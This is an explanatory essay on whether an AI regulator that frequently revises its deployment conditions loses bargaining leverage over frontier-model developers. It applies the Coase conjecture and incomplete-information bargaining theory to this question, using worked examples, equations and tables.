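# Does an AI regulator that keeps revising its deployment conditions lose the power to screen developers as review cycles shorten?

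## What is the regulator trying to learn, and how can an offer reveal it?

Governments have begun to attach conditions to the release of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These conditions can include a delay, a test by an outside laboratory, a limit on who can use the model, or a duty to report incidents. In June 2026 the US administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with each customer's access subject to approval, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. A developer can accept such a condition, or it can refuse or stall to see whether a milder one follows.

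Economists have studied this kind of bargaining mostly between sellers and buyers. According to one of their results, the Coase conjecture, a party that makes all the offers but cannot bind itself to future ones loses its bargaining power as the time between offers shrinks. Applied to AI, this would mean that a regulator that revisits its deployment conditions every week gets less out of developers than one that revisits them every five years. That would be a problem for regulators, because frequent review is also the natural response to a technology that changes fast.

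### What the developer knows

The developer has trained the model, tested it and talked to customers, while the regulator has done little or none of this. In the spring of 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that it would not yet release its Mythos model to the public, because internal tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security holes in widely used software. Anthropic knew this first, and the government learned it when the company chose to share it. Some in the US administration responded by pressing for government-monitored testing before release, according to the think tank AEI.

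Economists call such a privately known fact the developer's *type*. Here the type covers the model's capability, its risk and the value to the developer of deploying it. The problem is much older than AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014), in explaining its economics prize for Jean Tirole, noted that regulators often know little about the conditions of the firms they oversee. The economist Roland Fryer made the same point about AI developers in March 2026, and added that a firm aware of the regulator's ignorance will behave strategically. The standard theory assumes that companies know their own type, but *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of Fryer's article, notes that some do not, such as startups still learning what their systems do.

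*Strictness* is how much the regulator's conditions for approval cost the developer. Suppose a two-month delay costs a developer 3 units of profit and an outside audit costs it 1. A condition that requires both has a strictness of 4. If the regulator drops the audit, it shows leniency of 1 unit.

### Offer, refusal, wait, new offer

Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) set out the usual rules in their survey *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. Only one offer can be open at a time, and a refused offer lapses. In the version relevant here, the party without the private information, the regulator, makes all the offers, each of which is a level of strictness. If the developer accepts, it deploys on those terms and the talks end. If it refuses, nothing happens for one *review interval*, and then the regulator names a new level. The talks have no fixed last round.

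A developer loses by waiting because a launch next year is worth less than a launch today. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the share of a payoff's value that survives one review interval. A developer that values deployment at *v* and accepts strictness *s* after *n* refusals gets δⁿ(*v* − *s*). If a launch loses half its value with each year of delay, δ is 0.5 under yearly review, about 0.944 under monthly review, and about 0.998 under daily review. The developer is equally patient in all three cases, but under daily review one more refusal delays the launch by only a day, so the developer loses very little by refusing.

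Most of what follows uses an example with two types of developer. A capable developer values its model at 10, so it would accept strictness up to 10, while a weaker developer would accept only 4. The regulator cannot tell which type it faces, but it knows that 70% of developers are capable.

Suppose the regulator demands 6 and the developer expects the demand to fall to 4 at the next review. The weaker developer refuses because deployment is worth less than 6 to it. The capable developer would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by accepting now, or 10 − 4 = 6 by waiting. Under yearly review, the delay halves the value of that 6 to 3, so the capable developer accepts, which reveals that it is capable. Under monthly review, the delay reduces the 6 only to about 5.66, so the capable developer also refuses, and the regulator learns nothing from the refusal.

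An offer can reveal a developer's type because the capable developer loses more from a month off the market than the less capable one. Ausubel and colleagues describe refusal in these games as a credible signal of a low valuation because holding out hurts both types, but hurts the low type least.

### What counts as an equilibrium

In the example, the developer simply expected the demand to fall to 4. A full analysis has to explain where such expectations come from, and it does this using an equilibrium with updated beliefs. This equilibrium specifies a plan for each side and a belief for the regulator at every point in the talks. Each plan must be the best reply to the other after any history of offers and refusals. The developer therefore ignores any threat that the regulator would not want to carry out when the time came.

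The regulator's beliefs must follow from the developers' plans by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose that 70 of 100 developers are capable, that half of those 70 plan to accept the first demand, and that everyone else plans to refuse. Then 35 developers accept, and the 65 who refuse are 35 capable developers and 30 weaker ones. After a refusal, the regulator should lower its estimate of the chance that the developer is capable from 70% to about 54%. If all the capable developers had planned to accept, a refusal would lower the estimate to zero.

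### What the regulator could get if it could bind itself

*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself now to future offers, including a refusal to soften them. A statute that fixes deployment conditions for five years and gives the agency no power to waive them comes close. Guidance that the agency can rewrite at any time provides far less commitment. Outsiders have even less to hold a government to when the framework is unpublished, like the one behind what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a "de facto" US licensing system.

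Suppose the regulator in the example can commit to never changing its demand. If it demands 10, the capable developer accepts (assuming a developer accepts when it has nothing to gain by refusing) and the weaker one stays out. The regulator then obtains 10 with probability 0.7, or 7 on average. If it demands 4, either type accepts and it obtains 4. A demand between 4 and 10 still loses the weaker developer and obtains less from the capable one.

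A promise to soften later does not help either. Say the regulator announces that its demand will drop to 4 after a delay, and let *d* be the share of value that survives the delay. The capable developer can now wait for a payoff of 6*d*, so the most it will accept today is 10 − 6*d*. The regulator expects

0.7 × (10 − 6*d*) + 0.3 × 4*d* = 7 − 3*d*.

The sooner the regulator concedes, the closer *d* is to 1 and the more it gives up, so it does best never to concede. This depends on the mix of developers. If fewer than 40% were capable, a demand of 10 would bring in less than 4 on average, and the regulator would do better to ask everyone for 4 from the start.

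The figure of 7 is the benchmark for what a regulator without commitment can achieve. If the regulator holds out for it, the weaker developer never deploys. This happens in three cases out of ten, though a deal at 4 would have given the regulator 4 and left the developer no worse off. Once a developer refuses a demand of 10, the regulator knows it is in one of these cases. Ausubel and colleagues criticise the theory of optimal bargaining schemes for allowing "too much commitment" of this kind, because real bargainers may be unable to walk away from gains they know exist.

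When the regulator asks 4 of everyone, the capable developer keeps an *information rent* of 6, which it would have given up if the regulator had known its type. This outcome is also called *pooling*, because all types end with the same terms. The firm demand of 10 leads to *separation*, in which one type deploys under strict conditions and the other does not deploy.

*Screening* means designing offers so that different types of firm choose differently, and it does not have to take time. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole showed that a regulator can offer a menu of contracts and let each firm pick the one that suits it best. In the account by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a firm whose costs are high and hard to reduce picks a contract that compensates it generously for them, while a firm with room to cut its costs picks a different one. Fryer's proposal for AI works the same way. According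 to *WSJ Opinion*, a developer would choose between lighter compliance with full transparency to a certified auditor, and no transparency with strict liability for harm. Transparency does little harm to a safe firm but is ruinous for one with something to hide, so a risky firm prefers strict liability. In the simple game, the regulator can offer only one number at a time, so it has to screen by lowering its demands over time, which lets the developer choose between strict terms now and mild terms later.

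### Coase's seller

The conjecture goes back to Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). In VoxEU's retelling, one person owns all the land in the United States. The textbook advice to a monopolist is to sell part of the land at a high price and hold back the rest. But after that sale, the owner can earn more by selling some of the remaining land at a lower price, and then more at a still lower one. Buyers can see this coming and have reason to wait, so the owner is competing with their own future sales. If price cuts can follow one another quickly enough, buyers hold out until the price is close to the competitive level. Coase thought this would happen "in the twinkling of an eye" (quoted in Orbach's *The Durapolist Puzzle*).

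The regulator takes the place of the seller:

| Coase's market | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Seller | Regulator |
| Buyer | Developer |
| Price | Strictness |
| The most a buyer would pay | The most strictness a developer would bear (10 or 4) |
| Price cut | Leniency |
| Time between price changes | Review interval |
| Durable good | Approval that lasts |

Coase's seller faces many buyers, whereas the regulator in the example faces one developer of unknown type. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), who proved a version of the conjecture in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, point out that a market of many buyers is formally equivalent to bargaining with a single buyer whose valuation only the buyer knows. The 70% can therefore be read as the share of developers of a given type or as the probability that a single developer is of that type.

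The example uses two simplifications that hide more serious differences between the columns. In a sale, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so the example assumes that strictness is worth to the regulator exactly what it costs the developer. Real conditions seldom work like that. A delay that costs a company 3 might be worth 20 to the public if it gives time to fix a security hole, or nothing if nobody uses the time. The example also assumes that the regulator's own payoff does not depend on the developer's type. This suits a landowner, who has no reason to care who buys the land, but a regulator has every reason to care whether the model it approves is dangerous, and the most capable model may be the most dangerous one. Economists call the simple case *private values* and the harder one *interdependent values*. The standard example of interdependent values is a used car whose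 seller knows how reliable it is. Both simplifications keep the arithmetic short for now, but they will have to be dropped later.

### Two kinds of screening power

"Screening power" can mean the power to obtain stricter terms from the types of developer that can bear them, or the power to find out which type the regulator faces. A regulator can lose one of these powers and keep the other.

Suppose review is monthly and the regulator announces a demand of 4.2 now and 4 next month. The capable developer gets 5.8 by accepting at once and about 5.66 by waiting, so it accepts. The weaker developer waits for the 4. After one round the regulator knows which developer it is dealing with, but its demand was only 0.2 stricter than one that any developer would have accepted. That would be a poor result for a landlord or a car maker, who can use the information only to raise the price. But knowing which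 models are the capable ones could be very useful to a safety regulator, even on lenient terms, provided it can still act on the knowledge after approval.

### From land to language models

This analysis applies a theory about prices to AI policy. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published model of this exact game, in which a regulator keeps revising its conditions and a developer can hold out for better ones. The nearest is probably *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026). In their model, the developer has private beliefs about the harm its system may do, and it would misreport them to pay less if a tax depended on them. They propose two-stage approval instead. The regulator either allows release or orders a trial on a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide on wider release, so it never needs to learn what the developer believed.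 However, the model has only two periods, and the regulator decides without bargaining.

Other recent models have a similar limit. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator designs the rules and a provider with a private type decides whether entering the market is worth the fee. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) takes regulation as given and studies how developers respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on agreements between countries to restrain AI, comes with a statement that its game does not solve repeated renewals or renegotiation.

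The theorems about sellers are proved, but applying them to AI is an argument by analogy. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985) note in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information* that such results depend on the exact rules of the bargaining, so anyone who uses them has to show that those rules fairly approximate how the parties actually bargain. It would be a different game if the developer drafted the conditions and officials sent back changes.

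## Why does a regulator that cannot commit give way?

Under monthly review, the capable developer refuses a demand of 6 only because it expects a softer one later. That expectation makes sense only if the regulator will then want to give way. Economists showed in the 1980s why a seller would want to give way to buyers, and their argument applies unchanged to a regulator that bargains under the same rules.

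### The most eager developers settle first

If one type of developer is willing to wait for a better offer, every type that values approval less will wait too. Ausubel and colleagues credit this lemma to Fudenberg and colleagues. Economists call the resulting pattern *skimming*, because with each offer, the remaining developers that value approval most accept and the others wait.

The proof relies on the capable developer being able to imitate the weaker one. Suppose the weaker developer, whose model is worth 4, is willing to accept some demand today. If the capable developer, whose model is worth 10, accepted the same demand, it would get exactly 6 more, because both would bear the same strictness.

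After refusing an offer, the weaker developer could copy whatever plan the capable one would follow, accepting the same later offer on the same date. It would then get at most 6 less than the capable developer, and that shortfall would come at least one review interval later. Waiting is therefore worth at most 6δ more today to the capable developer than to the weaker one, while accepting now is worth a full 6 more. Since 6δ is less than 6, the capable developer must strictly prefer to accept whenever the weaker one is willing to.

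The same argument works for any two values, not only 10 and 4, as Pei (2023) shows in *Lecture 6*. He also warns that skimming can fail in other games played over time, because players care about what happens to them later as well as the current offer. In this game a developer earns nothing from its model until it accepts, so all it can gain by waiting is a milder demand.

By the lemma, after any run of refusals the regulator knows that developers above some value have settled and those below it have not. Another refusal can therefore only lower its estimate of the strictest conditions the developer would accept, so the only change a refusal can justify is softer conditions.

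The regulator stops softening its demand at 4, the lowest value any developer has. Suppose instead that everyone expected the demand to fall eventually to 3 and no further. Under monthly review, with δ at about 0.92, the weaker developer would gain 1 by accepting 3 next month, which is worth 0.92 today. It would therefore accept a demand of up to 3.08 now, and by the skimming lemma so would everyone else. The regulator would never need to go down to 3. The same reasoning rules out any other floor below 4. Once the regulator demands 4, every developer accepts and the talks end.

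### Two equations

With many types, we can rank developers from highest value to lowest and let *q* be the share that has already accepted. Because of skimming, *q* alone describes the situation. Let *v*(*q*) be the value of the developer at position *q* in this ranking, *P*(*q*) the strictest demand that developer will accept, and *V*(*q*) what the regulator can expect from the remaining developers.

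The regulator chooses how far down the line to go next. If it moves from *q* to *q*′, it has to set a demand that the developer at *q*′ will just accept, and everyone between the two positions accepts the same demand. So

*V*(*q*) = the maximum, over all *q*′ ≥ *q*, of *P*(*q*′)(*q*′ − *q*) + δ*V*(*q*′).

The first term is what the regulator gets now, and the second is what it expects to get from the remaining developers one review interval later. A small step lets it demand more from the eager developers but delays its agreement with the others.

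The other equation concerns the marginal developer, the last one to accept a given offer. If this developer strictly preferred accepting to waiting, the regulator could have asked for a little more. It must therefore be indifferent between the current offer and the next one. Writing *t*(*q*) for the position the regulator moves to after *q*, this means *v*(*q*) − *P*(*q*) = δ[*v*(*q*) − *P*(*t*(*q*))], or

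*P*(*q*) = (1 − δ)*v*(*q*) + δ*P*(*t*(*q*)).

The most a developer will accept is thus a weighted average of its own value and the next demand. As reviews become more frequent, δ approaches 1 and almost all the weight moves to the next demand, so the developer's own value barely affects what it will agree to today.

Together the equations describe a *stationary equilibrium*, in which a developer's answer depends only on the current offer, not on earlier ones. Assuming this does not change the outcome in the case considered here, even though a developer might reasonably remember how the regulator has behaved. Ausubel and colleagues collect results showing that when every agreement is worth at least some fixed positive amount, every equilibrium leads to the same outcome as a stationary one.

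### Working back from the last round

The regulator's best step depends on what developers will accept, and what they accept depends on the regulator's next step. One can solve the equations by working backwards from the end, where the demand is 4.

In an example with 100 developers, 70 are capable and 30 are weaker. After some rounds, all 30 weaker ones remain, along with *x* capable ones. The regulator can demand 4 and settle with everyone, which brings in 4(30 + *x*), or it can hold out for one more round. The capable developers know the demand will fall to 4 next round, so they will accept at most 10 − 6δ now. Holding out therefore brings in (10 − 6δ)*x* now and 120 from the weaker developers one round later, worth 120δ today.

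By holding out instead of settling at once, the regulator gains 6(1 − δ)*x* and loses 120(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ cancels, so the regulator holds out only if *x* is more than 20, whether it reviews its conditions every year or every day. More frequent review reduces the loss from holding out for another round, but it reduces the gain by the same proportion.

One round earlier, a capable developer that could get 4 by waiting two rounds will accept up to 10 − 6δ². By the same kind of comparison, the regulator gains from opening with this stricter demand only if more than 20 + 33.3/δ capable developers remain. With 70 of them, this holds when δ is above two thirds. Adding a fourth round at the start would require at least 109 capable developers, even under the most frequent review possible, so the talks last two rounds if reviews are rare and three if they are frequent.

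In the three-round case, the regulator first demands 10 − 6δ², and 50 of the capable developers accept. It then demands 10 − 6δ, and the other 20 capable developers accept. Finally, it demands 4, and the 30 weaker developers accept.

Identical developers act differently in the first round because the regulator's next demand depends on which developers remain. If all 70 capable developers accepted, only weaker ones would remain and the regulator would demand 4 in the next round. Each capable developer would then have done better to wait. Exactly 20 must hold out to give the regulator a reason to demand 10 − 6δ next, so the other 50 accept. For a single developer of unknown type, the equivalent is that a capable developer accepts the opening demand with a probability of five in seven.

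A regulator would not do better by bluffing. Gul and colleagues give an example with equal numbers of buyers who value a good at 3 and at 1, and a discount factor of one half. The seller asks 2 and then 1. If it opens above 2.5 instead, nobody buys, because everyone expects a price of 2 in the next period. One period later, the seller faces the same buyers, and 2 is still its best price. A regulator that opened at 8 under monthly review would likewise lose a month without changing what developers expect.

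### The theorem for the gap case

The example is what economists call the *gap* case, in which the regulator knows that an agreement with even the least eager developer is worth at least some fixed positive amount, here 4. Without a gap, there is no last round to work back from, and the theory's results are less clear-cut.

For the gap case, Gul and colleagues proved that, apart from knife-edge cases, there is only one equilibrium path. Along it, the demands fall from round to round until the last one equals the lowest value, and every developer settles after a finite number of offers. Their proof requires the values of the last few developers in the line to be close to the lowest value, as they are in the two-type example. Fudenberg and colleagues had already proved a version of the result, but they needed a smooth distribution of values and left open the possibility that the proposer chooses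 some offers at random. Gul and colleagues removed the smoothness requirement and showed that the proposer does not randomize along the equilibrium path.

The Coase conjecture for the gap case is that, for any margin ε > 0, if the review interval is short enough, the first demand is at most ε above the lowest value and every developer has settled by time ε. This holds in every equilibrium of the game.

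Ausubel and colleagues derive this result from a limit on the number of rounds. For a given mix of developers, the talks never last more than some fixed number of rounds, *N*, however frequent the offers. The delay therefore lasts at most *N* review intervals and disappears as the interval shrinks. The regulator's leverage disappears too. Any developer can wait for the last offer, so the capable developer will never accept more than (1 − δ*ᴺ*)·10 + δ*ᴺ*·4. As the interval shrinks, δ approaches 1 while *N* stays fixed, so this maximum falls to 4.

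*Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an intuition for why the regulator does not use frequent reviews to lower its demand in hundreds of tiny steps, which is that it would gain by skipping a step. Suppose the regulator reviews daily and plans to spread its concessions over a year. On an average day, about 0.2% of developers would accept. If the regulator skips one day's demand and moves directly to the next, it settles with everyone else a day sooner. With value decaying at a rate of 1 a year, that is worth about 0.011 early in the process. In exchange, the regulator gives the 0.2% slightly milder terms. One day's demand can exceed the next by at most about 0.016, since otherwise nobody would have accepted the stricter one, so the regulator loses only about 0.00003. It therefore gains hundreds of times more than it loses by skipping the step, and the same is true of the next step. Developers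 can work this out, so they never believe the regulator will follow the slow schedule.

The limit on rounds depends only slightly on the mix of developers. If just one developer in 100 were weak, the talks could last up to ten rounds, but under weekly review the opening demand would still be no more than about 4.95. A regulator able to commit would demand 10 and expect 9.9. Without commitment, it would get less than half of that because of the 1% of developers that are weak. Where fewer than 40% of developers are capable, however, the regulator loses nothing from frequent review, since it would ask for only 4 even with commitment.

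### The example at different review intervals

Ausubel and colleagues give a closed formula for the case of two types. The offer made *n* rounds before the last one is

(1 − δⁿ)·10 + δⁿ·4.

This is the marginal developer's equation applied *n* times. To get figures from it, suppose the value of a launch decays continuously at a rate of 1 a year, so that a year's delay leaves about 37% of it. This is faster than the halving in the earlier illustration, but the results depend only on the product of the decay rate and the review interval, so if value halved each year, yearly review would give the same results as review about every eight months does here.

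At this rate, the talks take three rounds if the interval is shorter than about 148 days and two if it is longer. Under 30-day review, for example, δ is about 0.921. The regulator demands 4.91 and settles with half of all developers, then demands 4.47 and settles with another fifth, then demands 4. Its average payoff is

0.5 × 4.91 + 0.2 × 0.921 × 4.47 + 0.3 × 0.848 × 4 ≈ 4.30.

| Review interval | Discount factor | Rounds | Opening demand | Regulator's average payoff | Longest wait |
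|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.368 | 2 | 7.79 | 5.90 | 1 year |
| 90 days | 0.781 | 3 | 6.34 | 4.73 | 180 days |
| 30 days | 0.921 | 3 | 4.91 | 4.30 | 60 days |
| 7 days | 0.981 | 3 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 14 days |
| 1 day | 0.997 | 3 | 4.03 | 4.01 | 2 days |
| Never revised (commitment) | – | 1 | 10 | 7.00 | Weaker developer never deploys |

The regulator can always get 4 units by asking every developer for 4, so commitment is worth another 3 units in this example. Without commitment, the regulator keeps 1.90 of those 3 units under yearly review, 0.30 under 30-day review and 0.01 under daily review. Most of the loss has already happened by the time reviews are 30 days apart, and the regulator loses only another 0.29 by moving to daily review.

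The developers gain more than the regulator loses. If every developer deployed at once, the combined payoff to the regulator and the developer would average 8.2 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4). Under commitment it is only 7, because the weaker developer stays out. It rises to about 7.86 under 30-day review and about 8.19 under daily review. The regulator's inability to commit therefore eliminates nearly all the waste from delay and refusal, but almost all of the benefit goes to the capable developer. Whether the public is better off depends on what stricter conditions would have achieved.

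### A more patient regulator

In the table, delay is assumed to hurt the regulator as much as the developer. This makes sense for a seller waiting to be paid, but it is less obvious for a safety agency, which may not mind if a launch comes two months later. Ausubel and colleagues note that the proposer, here the regulator, gains strength if only it becomes more patient, but loses its bargaining power if only the developer does.

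The difference can be large. Suppose the regulator's payoff decays at a tenth of the developer's rate. The backward calculation for 30-day review then gives an opening demand of 7.36 and an average payoff of 5.73, compared with 4.91 and 4.30 in the table. The regulator now finds it worthwhile to go through eleven rounds, and the weaker developer waits 300 days.

However, extra patience does not preserve the regulator's power in the limit as review cycles shorten. With the same tenfold difference and daily review, the talks take 19 rounds but last only 18 days. The opening demand falls to 4.29 and the average payoff to 4.12. This is consistent with a remark by Gul and colleagues that their results do not depend substantially on the seller and buyers having the same time preferences. They add that their methods do not cover buyers who differ from one another in patience. This gap matters for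 AI because a startup running out of cash and a company with large profits from other products may have very different attitudes to a three-month delay.

The theorem applies to a regulator that wants every developer to deploy eventually, on some terms, and would rather that happened sooner. The argument for giving way fails if the regulator loses nothing from delay, because it then has no reason to skip steps. It also fails if the regulator would rather the weaker developer stay out than approve it at 4. Many governments probably meet the theorem's conditions, since they also want the economic benefits of AI, but a regulator concerned only with preventing harm might not.

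### What the regulator still learns

As the interval between reviews shrinks, all developers settle almost at once and on nearly the same terms, so the outcome is close to pooling in strictness. Under daily review, the accepted terms range in strictness from 4 to 4.03, and the last developer signs two days after the first.

The regulator's other screening power is finding out each developer's type, and this seems at first to survive shorter review cycles. Half of all developers accept in the first round, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and these shares are the same for every review interval short enough to produce three rounds. All the capable developers accept in the first two rounds, leaving only weak ones in the third. A regulator that reviews daily would therefore know every developer's type within two days, far sooner than one that reviews every 90 days.

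Within this game, the regulator cannot use the knowledge that a developer is capable, because the developer reveals it only by accepting, which makes its terms final. Refusals are the only information the regulator gets in time to use, and they only lead it to ask for less. With many types instead of two, the sorting also becomes coarse. The number of rounds has a fixed limit however often the regulator makes offers, and it can divide developers into no more groups than there are rounds.

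The regulator could also easily lose this information, because the capable developer is indifferent between revealing itself and waiting. In the three-round case, accepting the first, second or last demand is worth exactly 6δ² to it today. It might well prefer to wait if being known as capable brought any further burden, such as closer monitoring after approval. The regulator could offset that burden with a milder demand, but only up to a limit. In the round before the last, the highest demand a capable developer will accept is 6(1 − δ) above the final demand of 4. If the burden is larger than 6(1 − δ), the regulator would have to demand less than 4 to get the capable developer to accept early, and the weaker developer would accept those terms too. The largest burden the regulator could offset is 3.79 under yearly review, 0.47 under 30-day review and less than 0.02 under daily review.

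## How short must a review cycle be before the leverage is gone?

The answer depends on how much a developer loses while it waits for the next offer. If delay reduces the value of deployment at a rate *r* per year and the regulator makes an offer every *z* years, the discount factor is δ = e^(−*rz*). As with two types, only the product *rz* matters, so weekly review at a decay rate of 100% a year has the same effect as review every ten weeks at 10%.

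In the two-type example, every developer would bear a strictness of at least 4. The collapse is slower without such a floor.

### Developers of every value

Suppose the values developers place on approval are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is a *no gap* case, because some developers value approval at almost nothing. Ausubel and colleagues trace the example to Stokey (1981), in *Rational Expectations and Durable Goods Pricing*, and Sobel and Takahashi (1983), in *A Multistage Model of Bargaining*. A regulator that can commit to a demand does best to set it at one half and never change it. Half of developers accept, so the regulator gets an average of 0.25 per developer.

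Without commitment, the example is still easy to solve. Once every developer with a value above *y* has settled, the remaining values range evenly from 0 to *y*, so the group differs from the original only in scale. We can therefore look for an equilibrium in which each developer accepts any demand up to a fixed fraction *k* of its own value.

Let *V* be the regulator's expected payoff at the start. Once only values below *y* remain, its payoff is *Vy*², since there are fewer developers by a factor of *y* and each will bear less by the same factor. To settle with everyone above *y*, the regulator has to demand *ky*. It chooses *y* to maximize

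*ky*(1 − *y*) + δ*Vy*²,

and the maximum must equal *V* itself. Together these conditions give δ*y*² − 2*y* + 1 = 0, so *y* = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)). The developer at *y* must also be indifferent between this demand and the next one, which means *k* = (1 − δ) + δ*ky*. The solution is *k* = √(1 − δ). The opening demand is therefore

√(1 − δ) / (1 + √(1 − δ)),

and the regulator's average payoff is half of that. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, no developer accepts a demand of more than a tenth of what deployment is worth to it.

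Ausubel and colleagues put a real interest rate of 10% a year into this formula. The opening demand is then 4.2% of the highest value with weekly offers and 1.63% with daily offers. The table adds other intervals and two faster rates of decay.

| Review interval | Opening demand, decay of 10% a year | Decay of 100% a year | Decay of 200% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 24% | 44% | 48% |
| Three months | 14% | 32% | 39% |
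| One month | 8% | 22% | 28% |
| One week | 4.2% | 12% | 16% |
| One day | 1.6% | 5% | 7% |
| Never revised (commitment) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Doubling any of these percentages gives the share of the commitment payoff that the regulator keeps. It keeps half when the review interval times the decay rate is about 0.12, which means a review every 43 days if the decay rate is 100% a year, or every 14 months if it is 10%. It keeps a tenth if it reviews daily at the 100% rate, or every ten days at the 10% rate.

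The leverage also disappears more gradually here than it did with two types. With two types, moving from 30-day to 7-day review cut the opening demand's margin over the final demand of 4 from 0.91 to 0.23, roughly in proportion to the interval. Here, about the same change cuts the opening demand from 22% to 12%. For short intervals, the opening demand shrinks with the square root of the interval, so reviewing four times as often only halves it.

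Because the number of rounds no longer has a fixed limit, the regulator takes smaller steps when it reviews more often. At 100% decay, the demand takes about 12 weeks to halve under monthly review and about two weeks under daily review. Daily reviews are 30 times as frequent, but they cut the halving time only to about a sixth.

Frequent review also sorts developers more finely because its steps are smaller. Monthly review takes ten rounds over nine months to settle with 90% of developers, while daily review takes 46 rounds over 45 days. With daily review, the regulator therefore learns more about each developer's value, and sooner, but still only once the terms are final.

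These figures describe a stationary equilibrium. Ausubel and colleagues explain that without a gap, there are also equilibria in which developers' responses depend on past offers, and in some of these the regulator keeps a substantial share even when offers are frequent.

### How fast AI models lose their value

A discount rate can reflect an asset's falling value or the chance that talks break down, as well as the cost of money (Dilmé 2023, *The Role of Discounting in Bargaining with Private Information*). For a frontier model, the falling value is probably the largest part, because the model competes with newer ones almost as soon as it is finished. A rate of 10% suits a buyer of land, which will be worth about as much next year, but it is probably too low for an AI developer.

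Release dates give a rough idea of how fast a model loses value. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was preparing GPT-5.6 by June 2026. If a model lost half its value whenever its maker replaced it, a new model every six months would imply a continuous decay rate of about 140% a year, and one every three months about 280%.

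Those rates may be too high, because customers who have built a product around one model do not all switch as soon as a better one appears. They may also be too low if a late launch lets a rival win customers for good. For a single frontier model, a decay rate of 100% a year, at which value halves about every eight months, seems a reasonable guess, and 10% seems far too slow. This guess is based on release dates, and revenue by model would be much better evidence.

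If it is roughly right, fast obsolescence considerably slows the loss of leverage as review cycles shorten. A regulator that reviews its conditions monthly keeps about 44% of the commitment payoff at a decay rate of 100%, compared with 17% at 10%. With daily reviews, it loses about 90% of the payoff even at the 100% rate.

Obsolescence also hurts the regulator. After eight months, a model that was worth 10 is worth about 5, so its developer will accept a strictness of at most 5. If the regulator gains as much from strictness as the developer loses, both sides lose value at the same rate, as the formula assumes.

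The slower collapse depends on the regulator approving each model separately. If it licensed the company instead, one approval would also cover every later version. The developer would then lose only one month out of many years of sales from a month's delay, and the relevant rate would fall back towards the interest rate. Under monthly review, the opening demand would be about 8% of the highest value instead of 22%. A regulator that approves models one at a time therefore has more leverage in each negotiation, relative to what is at stake, than one that licenses the developer once.

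### When one side loses more from delay

The uniform example has an equally simple solution when the two sides lose value at different rates. Let *D* be the share of value the developer loses by waiting one review interval, and *R* the share the regulator loses. The same steps then give an opening demand of

*D* / (*D* + √*R*).

Under monthly review, the opening demand is 22% of the highest value if both sides discount the future at 100% a year. It rises to 47% if the regulator's rate is only 10%, and falls to 3% if the developer's rate is 10% and the regulator's is 100%. A government that badly wants a new model's economic benefits this year would be close to that last case if the developer can live off its other products. This pattern fits Sobel and Takahashi's finding, as reported by Dilmé, that each side gains when the other becomes less patient.

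A patient regulator can therefore offset short review cycles, but as cycles shorten it soon needs extreme patience. A fixed demand of one half gives the regulator an average of 0.25. If delay makes the developer lose value at 100% a year, the regulator can match that average only if its own loss rate is at most 7.7% a year under monthly review, 1.9% under weekly review and 0.27% under daily review.

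With two types, even a more patient regulator loses its leverage once offers are frequent enough. Dilmé (2024), in *Bargaining with Binary Private Information*, proves this for any fixed pair of annual rates. The paper also proves that, for any fixed interval between offers, a regulator that becomes more and more patient ends up with the entire gain from agreement. In the example with values of 10 and 4, that gain averages 8.2, more than the 7 the regulator could get by committing to a fixed demand.

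When both sides were equally patient, the regulator held out for one more round only if more than 20 capable developers remained alongside the 30 weaker ones. If the regulator loses value at a tenth of the developer's rate, it loses about a tenth as much by holding out, so it does so even when as few as three capable developers remain. It can then keep lowering its demand slowly, collecting nearly 10 from most capable developers and later 4 from the weaker ones.

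If the regulator can commit and both sides are equally patient, it does best never to soften its demand. Dilmé shows that a regulator more patient than the developer would instead plan a concession in advance. With discount rates of 100% for the developer and 10% for the regulator, the best plan in the two-type example is to demand about 9.9 now and 4 after roughly four years, which brings in 7.73 on average. A regulator that can't commit could not keep to this plan.

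### A fixed last round

The analysis so far assumes that the talks can go on forever. If they have a fixed last round, the regulator's final demand is a real ultimatum, and the prospect of it strengthens every earlier demand. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, computed the uniform example for different numbers of rounds by working back from the last one. The table shows how much of the commitment payoff (0.25) the proposer keeps, as a share.

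| Number of rounds | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 83% | 62% | 92% |
| 50 | 83% | 48% | 63% |
| 200 | 83% | 48% | 23% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the proposer gets 0.229 when there are ten rounds but only 0.058 when there are 200. In the ten-round case, it could get nearly as much by refusing to deal until the last round and then demanding one half, since 0.99⁹ × 0.25 is about 0.228. With 200 rounds, the same tactic would yield only 0.034. For a model that loses value at 100% a year, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an offer every 3.7 days, so ten rounds take about a month and 200 take two years.

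The deadline for talks can therefore matter more than the number of offers made before it. In Dilmé's (2023) model, the proposer can change its offer continuously until a fixed deadline. When values are private, its payoff is exactly what it would get by waiting until the deadline and making one final demand. For a regulator that discounts future payoffs at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, that is 78% of the commitment payoff if the deadline is three months away, 37% if it is one year away and 5% if it is three years away.

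The developer's patience has no effect on that payoff. Impatience even makes the developer better off in this model, because an impatient developer's refusal is stronger evidence that its value is low, so the regulator softens its demand faster.

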